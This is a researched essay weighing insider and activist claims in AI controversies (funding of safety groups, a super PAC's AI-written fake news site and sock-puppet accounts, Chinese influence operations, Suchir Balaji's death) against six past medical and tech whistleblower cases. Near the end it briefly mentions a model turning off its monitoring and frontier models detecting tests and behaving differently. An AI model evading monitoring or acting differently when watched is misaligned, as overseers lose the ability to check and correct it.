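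The skeptics have motives too. Sacks has long wanted light regulation, and the unnamed Glasswing participant worried that the program would become a standard that put companies subject to it at a disadvantage. Those motives don't make them wrong either. A company's product can be dangerous even if the company profits from saying so.

### Who pays for the "doomers"?

Sacks has also accused people who warn about AI of being part of a "Doomer Industrial Complex". According to *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025), Sacks argued on X that a $1 billion network had manufactured Americans' distrust of AI. He drew on the work of Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has mapped hundreds of groups that favor strict regulation or a halt to advanced AI.

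Weiss-Blatt traces much of their money to a few donors in effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. The donors include the Facebook cofounder Dustin Moskovitz, the Skype cofounder Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. She says they have spent more than $1 billion studying or reducing the risk that AI could destroy humanity. Moskovitz's organization, Open Philanthropy, gave by far the most.

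The concentration of funding is well documented, and it matters because ten groups with the same donor are not ten independent sources. However, the $1 billion includes research, so it isn't the budget of a publicity campaign. Open Philanthropy has also funded technical work at OpenAI and Anthropic. It told Fortune that it supports "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on AI's risks and also values its benefits.

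Showing that donors controlled the groups would require other evidence, such as instructions from donors, grants that depended on a particular message, or groups that changed their position whenever a donor did. Weiss-Blatt calls the movement "a top down one". The student blogger Matthew Adelstein replied that the groups on her map share language but do not necessarily coordinate.

Sacks's evidence that the money changed public opinion is weak. He cited a poll in which 83% of respondents in China but only 39% in the United States thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The two countries differ in their media, politics and economies, so the gap can't show what American donors achieved. Adelstein adds that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, not the extinction risks these donors emphasize.

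OpenAI pursued a similar suspicion in court. In 2025, while defending against a lawsuit by its cofounder Elon Musk, it subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticized its restructuring, including the advocacy group Encode and the watchdog the Midas Project. Among other things, it wanted to know whether Musk was behind them. Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, said that Musk was not involved with the group and that a sheriff's deputy had delivered a subpoena to his home. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode's brief supporting Musk's side raised fair questions about its funding. Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee at the time, wrote publicly that the subpoenas didn't seem great.

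A subpoena is a demand for evidence, so it shows what OpenAI suspected but not whether the suspicion was correct. Encode's public brief shows that the group took Musk's side on that issue, but Encode and Musk could have wanted the same ruling without either controlling the other.

### Did someone orchestrate Coxon's resignation?

Coxon's warning that AI could kill everyone prompted theories about who was behind it. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2026) wrote that Coxon had been part of an organized ideological group before he joined either lab. Goertzel thought that Coxon's fear was heartfelt, but that his exit was part of a well-orchestrated media strategy.

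*Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar* (2026), from the media company Pirate Wires, cited unnamed sources who said that DEY., a public relations firm that represents prominent AI safety advocates, was booking Coxon's interviews. Coxon had said he was not working with any outside organization. One source also said the firm had booked interviews in advance for Nate Soares, another safety advocate, to overlap with Coxon's announcement.

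The timing matters because someone whose post has just reached a huge audience might hire a publicist only to handle incoming calls. If the firm had arranged Soares's interviews beforehand, however, it probably knew that the resignation was coming. Dated emails or booking records could show when the interviews were arranged. They could also show whether Coxon's denial was false. If it was, that would be a good reason to trust him less about his own publicity.

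People who expect attention often prepare for it, as Coxon did with his Wall Street Journal exclusive, so even proof of planning would not show that someone else wrote the post or persuaded him to resign. His early interest in AI risk fits a sincere resignation at least as well as an orchestrated one.

The newsletter Obsolete dismissed the theories, arguing that no fake grassroots campaign could spread a post so widely in a day, and that if one could, the AI industry would have a better image. This is a good argument against the idea that a campaign manufactured the whole response, but a weaker one against organized help at the start, because a publicist can launch a message that then spreads on its own.

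### Fake reporters and a fake doomer

Some accusations against the industry's political allies have much better evidence. Many concern Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposes strict AI regulation. Super PACs are US political committees that can raise and spend unlimited money on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Build American AI, a nonprofit affiliated with Leading the Future, does not have to name its donors.

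In April 2026 Calvin received an email from "Michael Chen", a reporter for a news site called The Wire by Acutus, who would only do an interview in writing. Calvin forwarded the email to Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project. Johnston found no trace of such a reporter (*The reporters at this news site are AI bots*, 2026). A detection program rated 69% of the site's 94 articles as entirely AI-written and another 28% as partly AI-written.

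The site's own code was more revealing than the results of detection programs, which can be wrong. It included a button labeled "Generate Story Draft" and a place to suggest questions for an "AI interviewer". Records on the site showed that reviewers typically took 44 seconds to work through the problems the software had flagged in an article. The site published 42 articles that the software had marked as needing revision. Anyone with a browser could inspect this material, so readers did not have to rely on Johnston, who was hardly neutral. OpenAI had subpoenaed his group, and he said that an anonymous account linked to the same political network had targeted him.

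Johnston's headline added that "OpenAI’s super PAC appears to be funding it". To support this, he traced a chain of connections from the site to the company.

| Connection | Evidence | How strong it is |
|---|---|---|
| Acutus to Novus Public Affairs, a Republican public relations firm | The firm's president wrote or shared two of the four X posts that linked to the site; the site quoted him and covered his clients' interests | Suggestive, but he could be a customer and not the operator |
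| Novus to Targeted Victory, a Republican consulting firm | Novus named Targeted Victory as a client on its website | Documented |
| Targeted Victory to Leading the Future | Targeted Victory's chief executive, Zac Moffatt, cofounded the super PAC | Documented |
| Leading the Future to OpenAI | OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million; its policy chief, Chris Lehane, advised on the super PAC's creation | Documented for the individuals; OpenAI denies funding it |

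Three well-documented connections can't make up for a weak one, and a business relationship doesn't show who paid for a particular article. The Tom's Hardware article *News site linked to OpenAI super PAC sent bots posing as journalists* spread the story further but largely repeated Johnston's findings, so it was not a second source.

In a statement that Obsolete reproduces, Leading the Future then said that a third-party vendor had apparently used the site "without our knowledge" and that the super PAC had ended its relationship with the vendor. The super PAC's money may therefore have reached someone who used Acutus, but nobody has shown that its leaders ordered the articles or that OpenAI knew about them.

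The evidence of paid influencers is more direct, because an agency tried to recruit the journalist Taylor Lorenz. She reported in Wired in May 2026 that marketers working for Build American AI were offering deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video presenting China's AI progress as a threat to Americans. Lorenz saw the offer herself, and an agency staff member described the campaign's aim to her. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* adds that, according to Lorenz, the agency said it reported directly to Josh Vlasto, one of the super PAC's two leaders.

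Lorenz and Johnston also connected Build American AI to two anonymous X accounts that seemed to be on opposite sides. "Doomers are dumb" mocked people who fear AI, while "John Doomer" posed as one of them. Two weeks before an attack on Altman, "John Doomer" answered a warning about AI with a picture of an assault rifle and the words "we don't call 911". In June, Build American AI admitted that an outside vendor had run multiple anonymous accounts that Lorenz and Johnston had exposed.

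That admission establishes the deception but not its purpose. The Tech Oversight Project's *Leading the Future Funding False-Flag Calls for Violence, Zombie Preemption Reemerges* treats both as settled. A "false flag" is an act people carry out while posing as their opponents, to discredit them. The rifle post fits that description, but a vendor might have meant the account as crude satire. The vendor's instructions would help show which it was, and whether anyone at Build American AI approved the posts.

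OpenAI's role is still in dispute. On May 3, Build American AI's executive director, Nathan Leamer, texted Transformer that four entities funded his project and that "OpenAI is just one of them". He later wrote that the "corporate funders all have a say" but dealt directly with Moffatt and Vlasto. Leading the Future's spokesperson said neither it nor its affiliates had ever received money from OpenAI. OpenAI said neither the company nor the Brockmans had donated to or been involved with Build American AI.

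These statements may conflict less than they seem to. Leamer also said that Leading the Future funds his group, and the Brockmans are among Leading the Future's largest donors. Their money could have reached Build American AI that way, even though they never gave to it directly, and Leamer may have used "OpenAI" as shorthand for its president. His texts are some evidence because he had no obvious reason to invent an embarrassing funder, but by his own account other people dealt with the donors. Build American AI's financial records would be better evidence.

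There is also some sign of influence. Build American AI endorsed an Illinois AI safety bill shortly after OpenAI did, although it had campaigned the year before for federal law to override state AI laws. Similar evidence about the safety groups would help Sacks's case if he could find it. The endorsement isn't conclusive, because the bill had already passed and the group may simply have accepted defeat. Two other major donors, the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, lead a firm that has long opposed state AI laws.

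### Chinese accounts and the data-center backlash

Companies have also blamed a foreign government's supporters for opposition to AI. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) described a group of ChatGPT accounts, probably run from China, whose users posed as Americans. The users produced comments and cartoons blaming data centers for higher electricity bills. OpenAI thought they probably worked for a private Chinese company with provincial government clients. It called the operation "Data Center Bandwagon" and banned the accounts.

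The report made much weaker claims about the effect. OpenAI put the operation in Category One, the lowest level on a scale of how far influence operations spread. The posts had stayed on one platform, and most got little or no visible response. This assessment is fairly credible because OpenAI needs data centers and would have benefited from finding that foreigners had stirred up the opposition to them.

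In August, X announced that it had found a farm of about 200,000 Chinese accounts, of which 200 had posted in ways that could manipulate the debate about AI and energy. It did not publish how many people had seen those posts. Darren Linvill, who studies online disinformation at Clemson University, searched an archive of suspended accounts for an unusual hashtag in X's screenshots. He found 90 posts, all from January, and at least 59 accounts with no engagement, according to The Next Web's *X said Chinese bots fuelled the data centre backlash. A researcher checked*.

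"No real humans saw these posts about data centers," Linvill said. A lack of likes and replies can't prove that, since people often read posts without reacting, and he may not have found all 200 accounts through one hashtag. But an account that X suspended after two or three posts had little chance to influence anyone. X's announcement, by contrast, got 3.2 million views.

Linvill also recognized some of X's examples from OpenAI's report, so the two companies had found at least part of the same operation. Their reports are not evidence of two separate campaigns.

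The covert operation was real, but the theory that it caused the backlash did not hold up. A University of Pennsylvania survey in early August found that 61% of respondents opposed new data centers in their area, up 12 points since February and March. Texas governor Greg Abbott, who had frozen construction that month, said he acted because of what constituents told him, not because of China. Samuel Woolley, who studies propaganda at the University of Pittsburgh, said every report he had seen on Chinese data-center propaganda came from a large technology company with a "vested interest" in building them. That interest is a good reason to check such reports, and in this case Linvill's check confirmed that the accounts existed but undercut the claim that they mattered.

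### Suchir Balaji's death

The most serious accusation concerns the death of Suchir Balaji, a 26-year-old former OpenAI researcher. In October 2024 he told the New York Times that he believed the company had broken copyright law in training its models. On November 26, police found him dead in his San Francisco apartment. The city's medical examiner ruled the death a suicide, and police said they had found no evidence of foul play.

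His parents do not accept that finding. They said he had been in good spirits and left no note, and they hired private experts who questioned the official account of the physical evidence. They also sued the city for police records. In February 2025, officials released the autopsy report, which upheld the ruling of suicide. Police said the apartment had been locked from the inside and that they had found no sign that anyone else was involved.

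By then many people were following the case. Musk, who was suing OpenAI, had replied to Balaji's mother on X that the death "doesn't seem like a suicide". The broadcaster Tucker Carlson interviewed her in January 2025, and that September he questioned Altman about the death. Altman said he believed it was a suicide. Congressman Ro Khanna had called for a full and transparent investigation without endorsing any theory.

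Balaji died about a month after publicly criticizing OpenAI, but the timing is not evidence that the criticism led to his death. Musk and Carlson brought the family's doubts to millions of people, but neither had first-hand knowledge of what happened. The family's experts did examine evidence, and it is reasonable to expect officials to answer their specific objections. The official finding remains suicide, and no public evidence connects OpenAI or anyone else to the death. Courts can judge Balaji's copyright argument on its merits, regardless of how he died.

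## What do past scandals in medicine and technology show?

Most disputes over insider claims about AI are too recent for anyone to know how they will end. Six older cases, three from medicine and three from technology, have each had about five years or more to develop. Some of the people who raised the alarm were right, one was badly wrong, and parts of three cases are still unresolved.

### Vioxx

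The US drug company Merck began selling the painkiller Vioxx (rofecoxib) in 1999. In November 2004 David Graham, a drug safety scientist at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), told a Senate committee that the drug had probably caused 88,000 to 139,000 extra heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths in the United States. He also said that FDA managers had pressed him to change his findings (Graham 2004, *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH, November 18, 2004*).

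Some of the evidence had been public for four years. In Merck's VIGOR trial, patients on Vioxx had at least four times as many heart attacks as patients on the older painkiller naproxen. The trial had no placebo group, so it could not show whether Vioxx was causing heart attacks or naproxen was preventing them. Merck chose the second explanation, and the *New England Journal of Medicine* article on the trial described the difference as a lower risk with naproxen.

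Readers of that article could not know that its count of heart attacks was incomplete. Merck's researchers submitted data showing 17 in the Vioxx group and 4 in the naproxen group, but the true figure for Vioxx was 20. *Expression of Concern*, by the journal's editors (Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, 2005), cited a memo that lawyers suing Merck had subpoenaed. The memo showed that at least two of the article's authors had known about the other three heart attacks four and a half months before publication. Merck replied that these happened after a preset cut-off date. The editors thought there had been ample time to add them, and found that someone had deleted other heart data from the manuscript two days before submitting it. Berman (2021) later used Merck's internal emails to trace what its scientists knew about the risk.

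According to KFF Health News' *FDA Silenced Expert on Safety Warnings for Vioxx, Sen. Grassley Says*, Graham studied the records of 1.39 million patients of the health insurer Kaiser Permanente, including 26,748 who took Vioxx. High doses of Vioxx carried 3.7 times the risk of a rival drug, Celebrex, and low doses carried 1.5 times the risk. An FDA director suggested by email that Graham change his conclusions because the agency was "not contemplating" a warning against high doses. At a meeting on September 22, 2004, a senior manager called the study "a scientific rumor".

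Eight days later Merck withdrew the drug because of results from another of its trials. That trial compared Vioxx with a placebo, so naproxen could not explain the difference. Nissen (2006), in *ADAPT*, notes that the trial's safety board had recommended stopping the trial because of heart and circulatory problems. More than four years had passed since the FDA received the VIGOR data in June 2000, and the label had carried a warning only since April 2002, according to *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* Graham testified seven weeks after the withdrawal, so his testimony helped explain the delay but did not end it.

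Graham was right about the danger, but the number of victims is less certain. His own study implied about 28,000 extra cases. He got the higher range by applying the risks seen in Merck's trials to American users. Reporters then made the figures harder to follow. HealthDay's *FDA, Drug Industry Under Fire on Safety* (2004) reported that Graham had estimated as many as 160,000 heart attacks and strokes, and had compared that number to 1% of Florida's population. In his written testimony, Graham attributed the 160,000 figure to another doctor, Eric Topol, and used the Florida comparison for 100,000 cases.

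Graham also objected that the FDA treated a drug as safe until someone showed with 95% certainty that it was not. He compared this to leaving an umbrella at home when the chance of rain is 80%. The comparison is loose, because a statistical test does not give the probability that a drug is harmful, but VIGOR shows why he was worried. Among patients who did not need aspirin for their hearts, 12 on Vioxx and 4 on naproxen had heart attacks. The risk was three times as high on Vioxx, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.91 to 12.78. Because the interval included 1, which means no difference, a strict rule would have counted the harm as unproven.

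The affair hurt the FDA as well as Merck. FDA managers had made anonymous calls to a whistleblower support group to discredit Graham, according to a Washington Post report summarized in California Healthline's *FDA Researcher Who Raised Concerns About Vioxx, Other Medications Feared Losing Job*. In 2007 Congress gave the agency power to order safety studies and label changes for drugs already on sale. Merck agreed in 2011 to plead guilty and pay $950 million over illegal marketing, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Pharmaceutical Company Merck Sharp & Dohme to Pay Nearly One Billion*, but the plea did not establish how many people the drug had harmed.

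### The MMR vaccine and autism

In February 1998 *The Lancet* published a paper by Andrew Wakefield, a researcher at the Royal Free Hospital in London, and 12 colleagues. It described 12 children with bowel symptoms and developmental disorders, mostly autism. The parents of eight linked the start of the problems to the MMR vaccine, which protects against measles, mumps and rubella. Wakefield and his colleagues wrote that they "did not prove an association", but at a press conference he recommended giving the three vaccines separately. Although he did not work for a vaccine maker, he had inside knowledge of his study because readers could not see the children's medical records.

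Readers could see that the study linking the MMR vaccine to autism had a weak design. It looked at 12 selected children and had no comparison group, so it could not tell a cause from a coincidence. Children get their first dose of MMR at about the age when parents often notice the first signs of autism, so some parents will notice the signs soon after the injection by chance. Suppose 600,000 children a year get the vaccine, 1 in 500 of them is autistic, and the first signs appear evenly over two years. In about 50 children a year, the signs would then appear within a month after the injection even if the vaccine had no effect.

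The British government and the manufacturers said that the MMR vaccine was safe, but this mainly reassured people who already trusted them. In late 2001 the prime minister, Tony Blair, declined to say whether his baby son had received it. He said he was protecting his family's privacy, but many people took his refusal as a sign of doubt.

Large studies answered the medical question before anyone established what was wrong with the original paper. A 2002 study of 537,303 Danish children by Kreesten Madsen and colleagues found that those who had received MMR were diagnosed with autism no more often than those who had not (relative risk 0.92, confidence interval 0.68 to 1.24). In 2004 the journalist Brian Deer revealed that lawyers preparing a case against the vaccine's manufacturers had been paying Wakefield, who had not told *The Lancet*. Ten of his coauthors then withdrew the paper's interpretation.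 Britain's General Medical Council, which licenses doctors, held a long hearing at which the children's records came out, and Deer found that the paper had misreported them. In 2010, 12 years after publication, the council found Wakefield guilty of dishonesty and *The Lancet* retracted the paper.

By then many parents had acted on the claim. The share of children in England who had received MMR by their second birthday fell from about 92% in the mid-1990s to 80% in 2003–04, and did not pass 90% again until 2011–12. Confirmed measles cases in England and Wales rose from 56 in 1998 to more than 1,300 in 2008.

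In 2014 the claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism resurfaced, this time involving an insider. William Thompson, a scientist at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), had helped write a 2004 study that found no link between the two. Brian Hooker, a vaccine critic, recorded phone calls with him. Thompson then said through his lawyer that he and his coauthors had left out a statistically significant result, which suggested a higher risk of autism among Black boys vaccinated before the age of three. He added that he would never advise parents to avoid vaccination.

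Thompson could testify that his team had left out a result, and he had documents, but the omission did not show that the vaccine caused autism. Researchers who divide children into enough subgroups will find some differences by chance, and some children already diagnosed with autism may have received the vaccine because special preschools required it. Hooker published a reanalysis that he claimed confirmed the risk, but the journal retracted it within months over his undeclared conflicts of interest and doubts about his methods. Wakefield nevertheless directed a 2016 film, *Vaxxed*, that presented Thompson's account as proof of a cover-up.

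Scientific evidence has not ended the public dispute. In November 2025 the CDC, then under Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., changed its website to say that the statement "vaccines do not cause autism" was not based on evidence. No new study had overturned the Danish result.

### Brook Jackson and the Ventavia trial sites

Ventavia, a Texas research company, ran three of the sites where Pfizer tested its covid-19 vaccine. Ventavia hired Brook Jackson as a regional director on September 8, 2020 and fired her 17 days later, on the day she complained to the FDA. *Researcher blows the whistle on data integrity issues in Pfizer's vaccine trial* (Thacker, 2021), a *BMJ* investigation, reported her allegations that Ventavia had falsified data, used poorly trained vaccinators and been slow to follow up on side effects. She also said it had unblinded patients by revealing who got the vaccine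 and who got the placebo.

Jackson gave the *BMJ* dozens of documents, photographs, recordings and emails. According to the trial court's order in *United States of America ex rel. Brook Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group*, her complaint lists 14 kinds of violation, and she said she had photographed used needles in the wrong bags and participants' randomization numbers in public view. Ventavia paused enrollment after she recommended it, then resumed on the first business day after firing her. The *BMJ* article showed readers little of this material. It quoted, for example, a list of action items that included talking to three staff members about "e-diary issue/falsifying data, etc.", but did not say which data or how much.

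Ventavia told other news outlets that Jackson had not worked on the Pfizer trial. The BMJ's *Responses to BMJ investigation* states that she had worked on it and had records to prove it. Pfizer said it had looked into an anonymous complaint in September 2020, made corrections where necessary, and found nothing that would invalidate the data. The FDA said it had full confidence in the data. The *BMJ*'s procedure was also flawed. Pfizer and Ventavia both complained that Thacker had not contacted them before publication, and the journal sent them its questions afterward.

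Jackson's complaint was about three sites out of 153. When she contacted the FDA, they had enrolled just over 1,000 of a planned total of about 44,000 people, or roughly 2%. Another former employee told the *BMJ* that the company went on to recruit many more. Pfizer's 95% efficacy figure came from 170 covid cases, 8 among vaccinated people and 162 among those given the placebo. On a rough calculation, if Ventavia's sites supplied 2% of the cases, or about four, moving all four from the placebo group to the vaccine group would lower the estimate to 92%. If the sites supplied 10% of the cases, moving all 17 would lower it to 83%. Even fraud at every Ventavia site therefore could not have made a useless vaccine look effective. Early in 2021 researchers in Israel, using separate health records, also found the vaccine 94% effective against symptomatic disease.

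On social media, the limited complaint became an accusation against the whole trial. On the day of publication, the account for Russia's rival vaccine, Sputnik V, wrote that "Pfizer falsified data", substituting Pfizer's name for the contractor's. Lead Stories' *Context Matters* (2022) describes a French politician's call to suspend the vaccine and a fake news site's report that Pfizer's chief executive had been arrested. Lead Stories, a fact-checking company, was defending the warning label it had put on the *BMJ* article after the journal called the label inaccurate, but the posts it quotes are clear.

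The article spread unusually widely. Grimes and Gorski (2025), in *Quantifying Public Engagement With Science and Malinformation on COVID-19 Vaccines*, counted 165,720 tweets linking to it. They also checked the earlier posts of the 68 accounts whose tweets about it drew the most engagement, and found that 52 were already hostile to vaccines. Of those 52, 47 added words such as "fraud" or "criminal", compared with 2 of the other 16. So most of this exaggeration came from people who already opposed vaccines, and the study can't show how many readers changed their view of the vaccine.

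Critics simplified the case too. Grimes and Gorski wrote that the *BMJ* had generalized from problems at a single center to the whole trial, but Ventavia ran three centers. They also wrote that the article offered no evidence of falsified data, although the list of action items was weak evidence of it. Gorski had attacked the article when it came out, so he was not a neutral judge.

Nobody has publicly established whether Jackson's original complaint was true. In January 2021 she sued on the government's behalf under a law against defrauding the government. The government later asked the court to dismiss the case, saying that it lacked merit and that the FDA had known of her allegations before authorizing the vaccine. On November 13, 2026, an appeals court upheld the dismissal. Willett (2026), in *United States of America ex rel. Brook Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group*, explains that such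 claims "remain the Government's to control", so the ruling did not depend on whether her account of the sites was true. The *BMJ* had asked the FDA why it had not inspected the sites after her report, but the agency declined to answer. Six years on, people can read the dismissal as confirming whatever they already thought of the FDA.

### Theranos

Theranos, a Silicon Valley company founded by Elizabeth Holmes, said it could run a wide range of medical tests on a few drops of blood from a finger. Two young employees, Tyler Shultz and Erika Cheung, saw the company's own device, the Edison, give inconsistent results and saw the laboratory discard readings that did not fit. By the time both left in the spring of 2014, Shultz had written to Holmes and complained to New York State's health department. His grandfather George Shultz, a former secretary of state who sat on the company's board, at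 first believed Holmes.

John Carreyrou of the *Wall Street Journal* published the first major story on the Theranos scandal in October 2015. Citing former employees, he reported that the company ran most of its tests on ordinary machines from other manufacturers. He could check their accounts against internal emails, and anyone could test the company's product by having blood drawn there and at another laboratory. Researchers at Mount Sinai in New York did this with 60 healthy volunteers and reported in 2016 that Theranos flagged results as abnormal 1.6 times as often as its competitors.

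Theranos called the first article "factually and scientifically erroneous" and blamed inexperienced, disgruntled former employees. Its lawyers pressed Shultz to sign statements and name other sources, and his parents spent more than $400,000 on his defense.

Theranos could not keep out the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that certifies medical laboratories. Cheung wrote to CMS in September 2015, and its inspectors arrived later that month, before the first article appeared. In January 2016 the agency found "immediate jeopardy to patient health and safety", according to Reuters' *Theranos lab poses 'jeopardy to patient health'* (2016). The most serious problem was in hematology, the testing of blood cells and clotting. Only 95 of more than 17,000 US laboratories had a deficiency of that kind, according to Business Insider's *'A very damning letter'* (2016).

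In *Proposed Sanctions* (2016), CMS rejected a reply that Theranos had sent in February. The letter shows how inspectors can test a company's account. Theranos had cited exhibits it did not send, and it said it expected no effect on patients without explaining how it had reached that conclusion. Laboratories must regularly analyze standard samples so that regulators can compare their results. In one round in 2014, four of Theranos's five values for troponin, a protein that doctors measure to detect heart attacks, were outside the acceptable range. Theranos had run those samples on a Siemens machine, so the results showed that the laboratory was badly run but did not test the Edison, the company's own device. CMS separately cited Theranos for having no quality control procedure for the Edison before May 15, 2014.

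Business partners reacted faster than the courts. The pharmacy chain Walgreens stopped sending samples to the California laboratory within days of the January letter, according to BioPharma Dive. In 2016 Theranos voided two years of Edison results, and CMS revoked the laboratory's certificate. The company closed in 2018. In January 2022 a jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors but acquitted her on the charges about patients. The federal finding came less than two years after Shultz and Cheung first complained, and the conviction came almost eight years after.

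### Bloomberg's Supermicro story

On October 4, 2018, *Bloomberg Businessweek* reported that Chinese agents had hidden spy chips as small as a grain of rice on server boards made for Supermicro, a California company. It said the boards had reached almost 30 US companies, including Apple and Amazon. Tech Monitor noted that Bloomberg had 17 sources, including six current and former senior national security officials, and that every company named in the story denied it.

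Bloomberg published illustrations but no photograph of a real implant and no laboratory report, and it provided no board that an outside expert could take apart. One of the few named sources, the hardware security researcher Joe Fitzpatrick, later said on a podcast that he had explained to the reporter how such an attack could work in theory, and that he was uneasy to find so much of his explanation in the story. If some of the anonymous sources had also described what was possible, or had heard about the same briefing, the 17 sources would amount to far fewer separate observations.

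Apple issued an unusually broad denial, saying it had "never found malicious chips" in any server and had never contacted the FBI about such an incident. According to Fox Business' *Chinese spying microchips found in Apple, Amazon computers*, Apple had removed Supermicro servers in 2015 and cut ties with the supplier a year later. That fits Bloomberg's story, but Apple said it had found infected driver software on one Supermicro server in a lab. It suggested that the reporters had confused this incident with the alleged discovery of chips. Apple's head of information security repeated the denial in a letter to Congress, as TechRadar's *Apple and Amazon deny allegations of server tampering by Chinese agents* reported. The letter carried more weight than a press statement because knowingly lying to Congress can be a crime.

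US intelligence officials also disputed Bloomberg's report (Federal Times, *Calls grow for Bloomberg to retract Big Hack report*, 2018). By late October nobody had corroborated it, and Apple, Amazon and Supermicro had asked for a retraction (*Bloomberg story to fuel suspicion of China's hardware*, 2018). In December an outside audit of old and new Supermicro boards found no malicious chips (iMore, *Did China hardware-hack Supermicro servers used by Apple and Amazon?*, 2018). However, Supermicro had commissioned the audit, and testing a sample of boards can't rule out that a few altered ones were sent to chosen customers.

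Bloomberg did not retract the story, and in February 2021 it published a sequel with more sources. Fortune (2021) discussed the sequel alongside the doubts about the original. Nobody has yet shown the public one of the chips, even though many security researchers had access to Supermicro boards and would have become famous for finding one. This counts against the story but does not disprove it, because the affected companies or the government could have removed the boards and kept them secret.

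Supermicro's share price fell by about 40% on the day Bloomberg published its story. The audit that supported the company's denial came two months later. Security researchers who had found the story technically plausible became more suspicious of Bloomberg's reporting on hardware.

### Frances Haugen's Facebook documents

Frances Haugen, a product manager at Facebook, left in 2021 with copies of thousands of pages of internal research and discussion. She gave them to the *Wall Street Journal*, Congress and the Securities and Exchange Commission, and testified to a Senate subcommittee that October. She mainly accused the company of knowing that its products harmed people, including teenagers on Instagram, and of putting profit first.

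Outsiders could study the evidence in this case, which Bloomberg's readers could not do. One slide from 2019 read, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." Facebook, which soon renamed itself Meta, accepted that the documents were genuine but disputed what they meant, saying that the one-in-three figure applied only to girls who had already reported body image problems. If 40 of every 100 girls had such problems, a third of them would be about 13 girls, rather than the 33 that the slide's wording suggests.

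Meta also said that for 11 of the 12 kinds of problem in the survey, all except body image, more of the girls who were struggling thought Instagram helped than thought it hurt. Neither side's figures could establish cause, because the surveys asked teenagers what they thought Instagram did to them. A girl may blame the app for a problem she would have had anyway, or fail to notice an effect it has. An experiment that randomly assigned some teenagers to stop using Instagram would give better evidence of cause, though it would still miss effects that work through a whole group of friends.

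The documents quickly established that Facebook's researchers had found reasons to worry about Instagram and had told colleagues about them. The company paused its plan for a children's version of the app within two weeks of the first articles, and dozens of states sued Meta in 2023. The documents did not establish how much harm Instagram causes, and researchers still disagree about that.

Haugen's disclosures gave politicians in several countries a reason to distrust Facebook's account of its own safety research. People still kept using the platform, which had 1.93 billion daily users in September 2021 and 1.96 billion in March 2022. But use is a poor measure of trust, since people may stay for their friends.

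### What settled these cases

The table compares the evidence and outcomes. "Time" runs from the first serious warning or publication to the event named beside it.

| Case | What outsiders could examine | What settled it | Time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vioxx | Published trial, with three heart attacks missing | A placebo-controlled trial; a subpoenaed memo showed who had known what | About 4 years to withdrawal | Danger confirmed; death toll uncertain |
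| MMR and autism | A paper on 12 children | Studies of whole populations; the children's medical records | Almost 5 years to the Danish study, 12 to the retraction | Claim false |
| Ventavia | A few quoted documents | Nothing yet for the three sites; separate data on the vaccine's efficacy | 6 years to the appeals ruling | Complaint untested in court; the claim that the vaccine's results were fake is false |
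| Theranos | Internal emails; comparison blood tests | A federal inspection | Less than 2 years to the finding | Claim confirmed |
| Supermicro | No physical evidence | Nothing yet | More than 8 years | Unconfirmed and doubtful |
| Facebook | Thousands of internal pages | The documents, for what staff had found | Weeks | Internal worries confirmed; size of the harm disputed |

In these cases, the type of evidence mattered more than the amount. Bloomberg's Supermicro story had more anonymous sources than Carreyrou needed for his first Theranos story, but it remains unsupported. Carreyrou's sources described things that readers could check by having their blood tested and inspectors could check in a logbook. With Vioxx, four years of argument about the VIGOR trial could not settle whether Vioxx was harmful or the drug it was compared with was protective. Settling that question took a trial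 with a placebo group.

Documents settled questions about what people knew and did, but were much less useful for establishing cause. Haugen's slides could not show what Instagram does to teenagers, just as Thompson's papers could not show what MMR does to children. An authentic document can therefore mislead people who use it to answer a question its writers never tested.

The firmness of a company's denial was a poor guide to whether the story was true. Theranos denied a true story as firmly as Apple denied one that nobody has confirmed. The details of the denials were more informative. Apple made specific statements about its servers and the FBI and repeated its denial to Congress, while Theranos attacked its accusers' character and sent CMS a reply with exhibits missing.

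Delay also caused different harms in the two cases. Patients kept taking Vioxx while Merck and the FDA argued over it. With MMR, parents refused a safe vaccine and measles came back while doctors waited for better studies. Always acting on alarming claims would have helped with Vioxx but done harm with MMR.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

All six disputes were mainly about things that had already happened, such as whether patients had heart attacks, what laboratories had reported, and whether chips had been added to the boards. Many warnings about AI, such as Coxon's, are forecasts, and a forecast of human extinction can't be tested in a controlled trial. The older cases are a better guide to insiders' claims about past events, such as whether a model turned off its monitoring or a manager ignored a test result.

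Medicine also has tests that both sides accept. Blood troponin has a correct range, and hundreds of laboratories can analyze the same sample. Researchers have no equivalent measurement of whether people can control an AI model, and they disagree about which test behavior would show that people can't. Some frontier models can also detect that they are being tested and may behave differently, whereas an inspector's presence doesn't change the result of a blood test.

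Finally, CMS could inspect Theranos because every US medical laboratory needs a certificate and has to accept inspections to keep it. No regulator routinely inspects AI companies' unreleased models. Outside evaluators mostly depend on access that the companies agree to give, so an employee in Cheung's position at an AI lab has no inspector with guaranteed access to write to. But the power to inspect is not enough on its own. The FDA could have inspected Ventavia's sites after Jackson's complaint, and the *BMJ* found no sign that it had.

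These six cases are also a biased sample because they are famous. People remember Shultz and Cheung because they exposed a fraud, and Wakefield because he did so much damage. People rarely hear of an employee who misread a log and dropped the matter, or of a company that fixed a problem after one email. The share of insiders who were right in well-known scandals is therefore not a usable estimate of how often insiders are right in general.

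Official figures are only slightly more helpful. In the 2024 financial year the Securities and Exchange Commission received about 25,000 whistleblower tips, more than half of them from two people, and paid awards to 47 individuals. Many of the unrewarded tips may still have been true, because the commission pays only when a tip contributes to a successful case with penalties above $1 million, and cases take years.

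## Do these narratives change whom the public trusts?
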